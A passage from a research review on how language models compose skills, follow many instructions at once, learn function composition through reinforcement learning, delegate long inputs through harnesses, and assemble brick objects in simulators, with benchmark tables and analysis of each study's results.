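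Both models also improved on sets of four skills, although no training text combined more than three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. The evidence supports a limited general ability. After the full training, LLaMA-2-13B succeeded 96 percent of the time with one held-out skill, 37 percent with three and 2 percent with five.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favored its own style in grading. To check, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade LLaMA-2-13B's texts on the full list of skills. For sets of three skills, scores rose after training from 7 to 57 percent with Claude as grader and from 2 to 33 percent with GPT-4. Both graders' scores therefore showed an improvement, but its size differed considerably between them.

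Texts that combined more skills were also more efficient training data. Training on a random sample of 8,000 texts, including some with three skills, produced a success rate of 11 percent on sets of four skills from the full list. Training on more than 10,000 texts with only one or two skills produced a rate of 1 percent.

### Four words in a set order

*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) uses a simpler task than Skill-Mix and separates composition from instruction following more clearly. Models are given four words, such as "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", and asked for a sentence that includes them all in that order. "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes, since other forms of a word count. "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" contains all the words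 but in the wrong order, so the model has composed a sentence without following the instruction.

This instruction goes against normal practice. *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation* (2023) reports that people substantially reorder the given words when they write such sentences. Sakai and colleagues gave each model 27,648 prompts, made from 192 sets of words in all 24 possible orders, with six wordings of the prompt. They also ran the prompts without the phrase "in the specified order" to see how often a model would keep the order anyway. The table shows six of the 36 models.

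| Model | All four words | All four in order | In order without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98.9% | 74.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3% | 66.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.2% | 50.3% | 25.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.5% | 28.2% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 95.2% | 27.2% | 25.5% |

The paper reports a best result of about 75 percent, excluding sentences with a missing word. As a share of all outputs, the result is 74.4 percent.

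OLMo-2-13B was good at composing but hardly steerable on this task. It used all the words 95 percent of the time, but the instruction about order raised its score by less than two points, compared with 55 points for Llama-3.1-405B. OLMo's score of 27 percent is therefore little evidence that it followed the instruction, because it scored almost as high without the instruction (last column).

Some models wrote the same sentence whatever order the words were given in. For one wording of the prompt, Gemma-2-2B answered all 24 orders of "dock, dog, jump, water" with "The dog jumped off the dock into the water." Other outputs failed because they left out a word. Given "number, wear, shirt, run", Llama-3.1-405B wrote about the large number on the back of a shirt that motivated someone to run faster, but left out "wear". A sentence about a large number of people who wear yellow shirts to run a marathon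 would have included all four words.

These scores depend partly on the prompt. When Sakai and colleagues added one ideal example, Llama-3.1-405B rose to 87.8 percent. GPT-4o improved by less than three points, and many smaller models got worse, perhaps because they copied the example's pattern instead of applying the rule behind it. All 36 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

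### Ten instructions at once

Using four words in order is a small demand compared with an ordinary request for a blog post, which may specify the length, the number of bullet points, a title and several words to avoid. If a request contains ten instructions and a model follows each one 95 percent of the time, with independent failures, it will follow all ten with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

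*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models behave this way. The researchers added between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, keeping the task the same as the list grew. A program checked whether the model followed each instruction. The table compares the measured results for ten instructions with two predictions, both of which assume that following one instruction doesn't affect the chance of following another. One prediction uses the success rate for a single instruction given alone, and the other uses the average rate per instruction when the prompt contains ten.

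| Model | Rate alone | Predicted for ten | Rate among ten | Predicted for ten | Measured for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 66% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 60% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

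The first prediction is too high for every model, while the second is close. Harada and colleagues found the same with a more careful version that used each instruction's own success rate. Across six models, predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average when those rates came from instructions given alone, and by 2 when they came from instructions given ten at a time. Failures are therefore roughly independent, but each instruction is harder to follow when given with others.

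Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B were equally good at following a single instruction, but when given ten at once, Claude followed all of them 48 percent of the time and Qwen 2 percent. A test with one instruction per prompt would not have shown this difference. Reasoning before answering seems to help. With ten instructions, o3-mini succeeded 53 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 78 percent at its highest. DeepSeek-R1, which checked the instructions one by one in its reasoning, scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering.

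Sometimes a model's compliance with one instruction falls far more than its compliance with the rest. In a companion test on short Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. One of the others was to include a licence notice, which the model may have written in long lines. If so, the failure came mainly from the interaction between those two rules rather than from the total number of rules.

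*SWE-IF* (2025) reports a similar decline in coding tasks. When given three or more instructions, most advanced models satisfied all of them less than half the time. The paper attributes the decline to the multiplication of probabilities. But a model that followed each instruction 90 percent of the time would still satisfy all three 73 percent of the time, so multiplication explains scores below 50 percent only for models that are much weaker on single instructions or that lose accuracy as instructions are added.

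Harada and colleagues also compared their checking program with GPT-4o as a judge. On prompts with ten instructions, the program passed 21 percent of answers and GPT-4o passed 66 percent. The Skill-Mix scores depend entirely on judgment by a language model, and no checking program can determine whether a sentence contains a metaphor.

### From ten rules to 160

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) extended the lists to 160 rules and used newer models. Each model wrote short essays under five fixed rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, plus a growing number of words that it had to use or avoid. A program checked 160 essays per model at each list length. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule. The last column shows what Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored if its failure rate per rule had stayed the same as it was with ten rules.

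| Rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 59% | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 12% | 31% | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |

If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's results imply that it broke about 0.6 percent of rules with a list of ten, 1.4 percent with twenty and 3.5 percent with forty. The failure rate per rule more than doubled each time the list doubled, even though the average rule got easier, because the demanding fixed rules made up half of the list of ten but only an eighth of the list of forty.

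The models could have followed most of their instructions and still scored zero. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of following each of 80 rules, it would follow all of them in less than 2 percent of its essays. That may be acceptable to a developer whose rules are mostly matters of style, but not if one of the 80 is a safety rule.

Changing the format or placement of the rules did not prevent the collapse. Eliav tried bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables, and put the rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message added 6.6 percentage points to the share that Claude Haiku followed, but lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7 points.

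Part of the decline may come from the essay task itself, since any writer would find it difficult to fit more and more required words into a fixed length. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, avoids this problem by giving the model a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The rules don't interfere with each other, and every replacement is either right or wrong. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly, or 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So a long list overloads this model even when the rules don't interfere, but Kutomanov tested only this model, which is small and dates from 2024.

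Kutomanov also reviews earlier tests that help explain the failures. In IFScale, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. When the list was long, most errors were omissions. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, whereas GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Another test spread up to six requirements over a long conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points on average, so some of the failures came from models losing track of instructions they were able to follow.

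## Training experiments: whether models learn to combine and break down tasks

Yu and colleagues could only estimate which Skill-Mix combinations were in GPT-4's training data, because outsiders don't know what that data contains. In a training experiment, researchers train a model on the parts of a task and choose which combinations of them to leave out. The model can't succeed on those combinations from memory, and its failures are easier to interpret because the researchers can check whether it learned each part.

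In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that transformers, the networks behind most language models, lost accuracy as problems required more steps that built on earlier ones. Models now usually write out intermediate steps before answering, which provably lets a transformer compute more than it can by answering at once, but errors still build up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) studies recent models doing chains of arithmetic, such as tripling 2 and subtracting 1, then doubling the result and adding 4. It suggests that noise accumulating inside the network may explain the mistakes better than a limit of the architecture does.

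### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that change a string of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that the model could not guess what each one did. Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g adds the reversed string to the end. Applying f and then g to "see" gives "se" and then "sees". The other order gives "seeees" and then "ses", so a model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

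The model first computed the results of single functions with their definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, about 116,000 examples. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, made the model memorize what each function name meant.

They then divided the functions into two groups. In a second round of training, the model practised with one group, and the test used combinations from the other. The researchers compared three kinds of practice:

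| Second round of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | not given |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | about 15% |

The model in the first row got about 90 percent of single functions right but could rarely combine them. Training on pairs of functions helped only when it used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers without showing the model how to reach them. After this training, the model also solved some problems that combined three, four or five functions, although it had trained only on pairs.

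On problems with three functions, the other models ignored part of the chain in more than half of their answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs did not make this error, and most of its failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

Accuracy still fell faster than it would if errors on each function were independent. In that case, a success rate of 64 percent on pairs would imply 80 percent per function, 51 percent for three functions and 41 percent for four. Accuracy may have fallen faster because several of the functions lengthen the string, which gives later functions harder inputs. *Debugging code world models* (2026), which tested models trained to predict what programs do, supports this explanation. The models' accuracy on chains of these string functions dropped sharply as the chains got longer, even for functions they usually got right alone. Chains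 of five functions on numbers, lists and other kinds of data did not cause the same drop.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or, as critics argue, only makes it more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally. They let the original and trained models try each problem up to 1,024 times. On problems with one or two functions, the original model caught up as the attempts increased, as the critics would expect. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The trained model had therefore learned to solve problems that the original model practically could not.

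Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). In a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, reinforcement learning on strings raised accuracy with three numbers from 17 to 35 percent. A model without those basics failed completely. The gain was much smaller with four numbers, where accuracy reached only about 6 percent.

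### How much practice at combining a model needs

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study, seems to contradict these results. Reinforcement learning improved its models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69 percent, but almost never enabled them to solve problems that needed two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training included no combined problems. Their own model failed in the same way when trained only on single functions.

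Training on combined problems has also helped models with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills if they have seen no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with three to five parts. The models already had the separate skills, but they improved only if their earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine skills without having seen worked combinations.

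The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues had the model try each training problem 16 times and discarded problems it never solved. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, the model would solve about 81 percent of problems at least once, but at 0.1 percent it would solve fewer than 2 percent. Their model could already solve some two-part problems, whereas a model that starts training on problems with three to five parts may almost never receive a reward.

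Models can learn to combine functions from a few example combinations when the functions fit together in a regular way. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), each problem had five positions, and each position could hold one of four functions or be left empty, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Small transformers trained on 30 to 100 of these handled the full range almost perfectly, while models trained only on single functions did not.

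Whether models learn to solve a problem depends on its structure as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones. The models continued to struggle with expressions that had most of their operations on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). This may be partly because a model writing from left to right has to choose the first number before it has worked out the rest.

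Rejection fine-tuning did poorly in another controlled experiment. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial grammar and knew everything the model had seen in its first round of training. Reinforcement learning produced composed strategies that the model could reuse, while rejection fine-tuning led to many invalid shortcuts.

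### Single operations and whole sequences

String functions form a simple chain, but many tasks have steps that branch and rejoin. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered both kinds of task using data structures, which programs use to store information. In a single-operation task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

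They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on sequences, with the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. There were three levels of difficulty:

- **One repeated skill**, such as a series of insertions. Training on single insertions improved the model on series only slightly, while training on series improved it on both.
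- **Alternating skills**, such as insertions mixed with deletions. Training on single operations now gave little or no gain on sequences, and the same happened with two other models.
- **Branches that merge.** Training on single operations again gave little gain, and accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Training on whole problems worked much better, but accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

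Merging is hard because a model may need more than the answer to each part. Suppose it has to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest total in [2, −1, 3, −4] and handles each half separately. The best run is 2 in the left half and 3 in the right, but the best overall is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which crosses the middle. The model therefore has to remember the best run that touches the middle in each half, and retrieve both when it joins the halves.

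The model that trained on sequences may have had more practice, because each sequence contains several operations. But a difference in practice cannot explain the result for branching problems, where all the models were nearly perfect on the single operations.

He and colleagues explain the result with a bound on how often a model fails on a sequence:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations in its training set, and C measures how well those operations match the ones in sequences. To find C, we take each situation that can arise, divide the number of times it occurs in an average correct sequence by its share of the training set, and keep the largest result. If the match is perfect, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1 percent error rate could fail on up to 10 percent of ten-step sequences.

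The bound is much higher when the training set is a poor match for the sequences. If deleting from a nearly empty list happens once in every sequence but makes up only 1 percent of the training set, C is at least 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the bound rises to 100 percent. A model that always got this case wrong could still score 99 percent on single operations, but it would fail every sequence. Branching problems have no finite bound if the model has to choose between several available steps, because single-operation training never includes such a choice.

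Conversely, a mistake in the first operation normally makes the whole sequence wrong, so a model that does well on sequences must usually get the first one right.

Training on sequences did not teach models skills they lacked. He and colleagues tested the trained model on structures with several dimensions, and on stories about clinic appointments and travel between galaxies that it had to translate into data-structure problems. Performance improved only modestly. In a small trial with software tools, models trained on requests needing several tool calls also handled single calls well, but training on single calls did not prepare models for requests needing several.

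### When two learned skills interfere

In these experiments, the skills shared one set of parameters. Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and store each skill in a separate block of numbers placed before the input, much like the steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tests whether such blocks work together. Each block had 20 rows and stored one operation, such as shifting digits to the left or swapping neighbours. Shifting turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping then gives 66747328.

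The researchers combined two skills in two ways. In the one-call method, the model received both blocks and the input together and had to give the final answer. In the two-call method, the model applied the first skill in one call, then applied the second skill to the result in a fresh call. Across four models with digit tasks and three with edits to short records, average accuracy was 0.9 to 7.6 percent with one call and 88.2 to 100 percent with two. The two-call method uses more computation and gives the model an explicit intermediate answer, but its success shows that both skills worked.

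Position caused part of the problem. When 20 empty positions separated a digit skill from its input, 63 of 66 trained blocks stopped working. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random or neutral material between each skill and its input. On the smallest model, every skill then worked with such material inserted, but another trained skill in the same place still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases.

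They also inserted a random block with the same length and scale as the trained one. On the two smaller Qwen models, most skills still worked with the random block but not with the trained one, so something about the second skill's content caused the interference. The evidence was weaker on the other two models, where the random block often disrupted skills too. Experiments on the models' internal activity did not identify a cause.

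Two skills could work together if one had been trained alongside the other, but this success was surprisingly specific. The table shows median accuracy in one call when the partner block was the same as in training, a new block for the same operation, or a block for an operation absent from training.

| Partner block | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
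| New block, same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Operation absent from training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every replacement block scored at least 90 percent on its own. The first skill had apparently adapted to one particular block rather than to the operation that block performed, so improving one skill in a library may break its combinations with others.

Retraining one skill on eight combined examples improved the pair, but the skill's median accuracy on its own fell to between 1 and 23 percent. Also training on the original task kept that accuracy at 89 percent or above, but used twice as many examples. With much more training on the smallest model, the retrained skills reached 90.4 percent accuracy in the pairs they were trained on, but only 10.4 percent when they followed a new partner skill.

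A shared connector between blocks did no better with new partners, unlike the learned "and" of Radevski and colleagues. They combined behaviours that apply to the text at the same time, such as writing in Spanish and keeping to a word count. In this experiment, the second operation needs the result of the first, which may be harder to arrange with a connector.

Skills written as ordinary instructions sometimes combined better than learned blocks. On the largest record-editing model, 16 of 18 pairs of instructions for editing different fields worked about as well in one call as in two, while the learned blocks interfered with each other on all 18 pairs. The written skills also included worked examples, so the comparison does not show that text itself is the better format, but we should not assume that written skills fail as badly as learned blocks.

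### Handing short pieces to fresh calls

If skills interfere with each other in one call, a program can give each piece of work a separate call. The Recursive Language Model is designed to do this with very long inputs. It is a harness, meaning the program around a model that supplies its context and tools. It stores the input in a Python session instead of putting it all in the prompt. In the main call, the model receives the question and writes code to inspect and split the input. The code can send short pieces to new calls of the same model, and only what it prints returns to the main call.

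In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this both with the harness and with the bare model, which received the whole input at once. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last row is the simple average of the six tasks.

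| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Bare model, trained | With harness | With harness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving hidden items (MRCRv2) | 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Tracing links in a network (GraphWalks) | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Questions about documents (LongBench Pro) | 8 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Counting categories (OOLONG) | 8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
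| Listing pairs of records (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Choosing the best answer (Ada-LEval) | 16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

Training with the harness carried over far better, but the retrieval task exaggerates the gap. Its inputs had 2 to 4 million tokens, while the bare model's normal limit is about 262,000. Extending that limit did not help much. Without this task, the averages after training are 0.28 for the bare model and 0.64 with the harness. The tests were small, with 20 questions for the pairs task and 50 for most of the others.

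One counting task shows what the model learned. In training, it received 787 general-knowledge questions and had to decide whether more of them had a place or a person as the answer. The long version had 6,374 questions and asked whether people were more common than "entities", meaning concrete things. The model proceeded as follows:

1. It printed the first 500 characters to see the format.
2. It wrote code to extract the questions, and tried out a labelling prompt on five of them.
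3. It divided all the questions into 319 batches of up to 20 and sent each batch to a fresh call for labelling.
4. It counted the labels in code and found 1,442 people and 568 entities.
5. It noticed six labels of "country", which was not one of the allowed categories, and added them to the places after another test call.
6. It answered, correctly, that people were more common.

The short version had used nearly the same program as the long one, with 41 fresh calls instead of 321. Each call received about 20 questions in both versions, so none had an input of unfamiliar length. The final answer would also have been the same if more than 400 of the questions labelled as people had been entities. Requiring exact counts would have tested the labelling more strictly.

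### Whether the model or the harness does the composing

The harness arguably deserves the credit because a program did the splitting, remembering and counting, much as Noever's Python library handled the coordinates of the bricks. The model labelled 20 questions at a time, which it could already do. Changing the harness also changed the result. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with Pi, a harness for coding agents that lets a model delegate work to helpers, but not from inside a program it has written. The model's average on the six long tasks rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. On counting tasks, it often learned to read a fixed part of the input, which was enough for short inputs but not for long ones.

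When the trained model could run code but not make fresh calls, it scored 0.84 on the network task, where code can trace the links by itself. It scored 0.00 on counting categories, because code can't determine whether a question is about a person.

The argument for crediting the model is that the harness is not programmed to solve any of these tasks. It lets the model run code and make calls, but the model must decide where to split the input, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Before training, the harness raised the average only from 0.20 to 0.22. Training raised it to 0.68 with the same harness, so that gain came from changes in the model. The prompt included advice about delegating work, but removing that advice made little difference except on the retrieval task.

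A comparison of two models on eight harder benchmarks also favours this view. Adding the untrained harness lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score from 22.6 to 15.3 out of 100, but raised the average of Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, from 30.5 to 46.1.

On average across the six tasks, training alone added 0.03 and the harness alone added 0.02, but the two together added about 0.47. These averages suggest that nearly all of the gain came from using the harness with a model that had learned to use it. The model can plan a decomposition itself, but it needs the harness to carry out the plan over millions of tokens. A buyer who will use the whole system can rely on the combined score, but it is poor evidence of what the model can do alone or in a different harness.

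A model's skill at decomposition can also be narrow. Training on the six short tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark and create easier practice tasks that required the same strategy but had different content. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced the fresh calls, so the model practised only the planning. Fine-tuning on about 9,500 records of successful work raised the average to 58.5. This method teaches decomposition efficiently, but because the practice tasks imitated the benchmarks' strategies, the gain is weaker evidence that the model could devise a strategy for an unfamiliar kind of task.

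The researchers also joined tasks into chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. They chose tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5 percent of the time, so it would complete about 90 percent of the chains if its successes were independent. The model completed 55.2 percent when it worked through all four tasks in one main call. Suggesting that it pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2 percent, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5 percent. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate from 19.3 to 9.9 percent. Learning to pass tasks on did not make up for that model's unreliability on the individual tasks.

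## Simulated assembly: building an object from a stock of bricks

Training experiments often use strings and lists because a program can check every answer. A brick simulator allows the same kind of check on assembly. In the 2023 LEGO dialogue, nobody knew which bricks the kit contained, and there was no finished chair to compare with the instructions. A simulator can provide a fixed stock of bricks and a known target, and test each placement as the model makes it. If a build fails, the experimenter can find the first wrong step and see whether the model chose the wrong brick or put the right one in the wrong place.

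### Choosing a brick and placing it

In *Brick-Composer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced BC-Bench, which tests whether a multimodal model can follow a picture manual. They collected 102 brick objects designed by people and replayed the construction of each one in a simulator. Twenty of the objects, with 1,013 steps in total, form the test, and the other 82 are for training.

Each step has two tasks. In brick selection, the model receives six views of the object before the step, six views after it with the new brick outlined in red, and a grid of all remaining bricks. It answers with a row and a column, and any identical brick also counts as correct. In pose estimation, the model receives pictures of the brick to place and of the unfinished object, both marked with coordinates. It gives the brick's position as three numbers and its rotation as nine, as in a line of an LDraw file.

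The position error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and correct positions. The rotation error is the angle between the predicted and correct orientations:

θ = arccos[(trace(RᵀP) − 1) / 2]

Here R is the correct rotation matrix, P is the predicted one, and the trace is the sum of the three numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In one example from the paper, a small plate needed a quarter turn, but the model predicted no turn. The trace is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is arccos(0), or 90 degrees. The plate was also 23.7 LDraw units from its correct position, a little more than the width of one stud (20 units, or 8 millimetres).

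The strict step success rate is the share of steps on which the model chooses the right brick and gives its exact pose. The only allowance is for symmetry, so a brick that looks the same after a half turn can face either way. Every step starts from a correctly built object, so earlier mistakes do not carry over.

| Model | Right brick | Average position error | Average rotation error | Step success | Step success on best object |
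|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 13.5 studs | 63° | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 13.2% | 11.1 studs | 88° | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 22.8% | 10.5 studs | 62° | 0.36% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 37.4% | 15.7 studs | 83° | 0.18% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.9% | 15.5 studs | 75° | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trained | 18.0% | 6.2 studs | 45° | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B, trained | 68.2% | 3.3 studs | 38° | 14.3% | 41.6% |

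GPT-5.4 chose the right brick 43.9 percent of the time but completed only 0.18 percent of steps, or about two steps in the whole test. The highest completion rate for an untrained model, 0.36 percent, is about four steps, so the counts are too small to rank the untrained models. Choosing bricks and positioning them also seem to need different abilities, since GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5-27B were the best untrained models at choosing bricks but had the largest position errors.

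Training helped a lot, but not enough for the model to build a whole object. The trained Qwen model completed 41.6 percent of steps on its best object out of 20. At that rate, if its successes were independent, it would complete ten steps in a row about once in 6,400 attempts, and the test objects average about 50 steps.

Placement remained the main obstacle. The trained model chose the right brick on 68.2 percent of steps but completed only 14.3 percent of steps, so when it had the right brick, it gave the exact pose only about a fifth of the time. If it were equally accurate at placement on the other steps, choosing the right brick every time would raise its success rate only to about 21 percent.

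### Three kinds of training material

Liu and colleagues trained the two models on human designs, feedback from the simulator and randomly generated objects. The table shows how strict step success changed as they added each kind of training data.

| Training or prompting | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Prompt with feedback, no training | 0% | 0.27% |
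| Training on human designs | 0.72% | 5.4% |
| Training on human designs and feedback | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Training on all three | 4.4% | 14.3% |

To give feedback, the simulator carries out the model's prediction and returns a picture with the misplaced brick in red. The model then tries again. The feedback did not help the untrained models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' unfamiliarity with pose estimation and to the extra pictures they had to interpret. In the paper's example, the feedback also includes the size of the error but not its direction. The model has to work out the direction from the picture, and it was already bad at reading positions from pictures. Feedback became useful once the model had learned something about the task from human designs, but it adds about an hour to a 70-step object.

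Training on the random objects produced the largest gain, and it helped the models build human designs even though the random objects do not represent anything. A program made about 700 of these objects by attaching bricks wherever they would fit, which produced more than 40,000 training steps. That is about ten times as many as the human designs provided, so the gain may come mostly from the amount of practice. The models probably became better at judging where bricks go, since random objects contain little information about how to design a chair or a car.

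### What an exact pose measures

Under the strict criterion, a brick that is one LDraw unit out of place fails just as one at the wrong end of the object does. On its best object, the trained Qwen model had an average position error of 14.3 units, which is less than one stud. Real bricks snap onto studs, so a person following the model's instructions would correct many small errors without noticing. For bricks that line up with the grid, rounding each position to the nearest stud would similarly correct errors of less than half a stud in each direction.

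An error of a full stud is more serious because it can leave a hole in a wall or block the next brick. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system could correct small deviations. Reporting success at several tolerances would show how many failures were only small, harmless deviations.

Requiring exact poses also tests spatial perception at least as much as composition. The pictures show the object before and after the step, so the model does not decide what to build or which part comes next. It has to read coordinates from a drawing and express an orientation as nine numbers. Many people who can easily assemble a LEGO set from its manual could not do that. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot combine parts. Repeating the test with the unfinished object described in LDraw text instead of pictures could separate the two abilities.

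### Writing a program that builds the object

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *DailyBrick*. The model receives a request in words, such as "a bath duck", and writes a program that builds the object brick by brick. DailyBrick is a harness, like the one that split long inputs into short calls, but it divides the work into design stages. The early stages interpret the request, the middle ones plan the structure and its supports, and the last ones produce the program. In most stages, one copy of the model makes a plan, a second carries it out and a third criticises the result.

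The program can call ready-made procedures for parts such as a wall, a chassis or a roof. A compiler turns the program into a list of placements, and a checker replays the list from the beginning, testing whether each brick avoids collisions, has matching connectors and is supported. When a step fails, a reviewer tries to trace the failure to the stage that caused it. If a roof brick has nothing to rest on, for example, the fault may be in the plan for the walls, in which case moving that brick would not fix it.

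Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 18,653 requests. They compared it with models working alone and with two language models trained to build with bricks, BrickGPT and BrickNet. BrickGPT places eight types of brick on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. BrickNet uses thousands of part types and predicts how each new part connects to the earlier ones, instead of predicting its coordinates.

| System | First sequence passes every step | Accepted after retries |
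|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| BrickNet | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B alone | 88.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| DailyBrick with Qwen3.6-27B | 96.0% | 83.4% |
| DailyBrick with GPT-6 Astra | 97.4% | 88.5% |

A design is accepted only if it also satisfies the request, so the acceptance rate can be lower than the pass rate even after retries. The reviewer that guides DailyBrick's repairs also decides whether to accept the result, so the acceptance rate partly reflects how well the system satisfies its own reviewer.

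With Qwen3.6-27B, adding the building procedures raised the share of valid finished objects from 88 to 100 percent, but acceptance only from 63 to 68 percent. Adding the reviewer then raised acceptance to 83 percent.

The figures for finished objects need more caution. Zhang and colleagues report that all of GPT-6 Astra's objects were valid even without DailyBrick, although more than a tenth of its building sequences failed. Both can be true, since a sound design can come with building steps in an impossible order. But validity without special building tools was much lower in two other studies, the test of 512 descriptions by Pun and colleagues and *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which requires larger and more detailed designs.

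| System | Zhang and colleagues | Pun and colleagues | Kulits and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| BrickNet | 97% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra without building tools | 100% | 69% | 40% |

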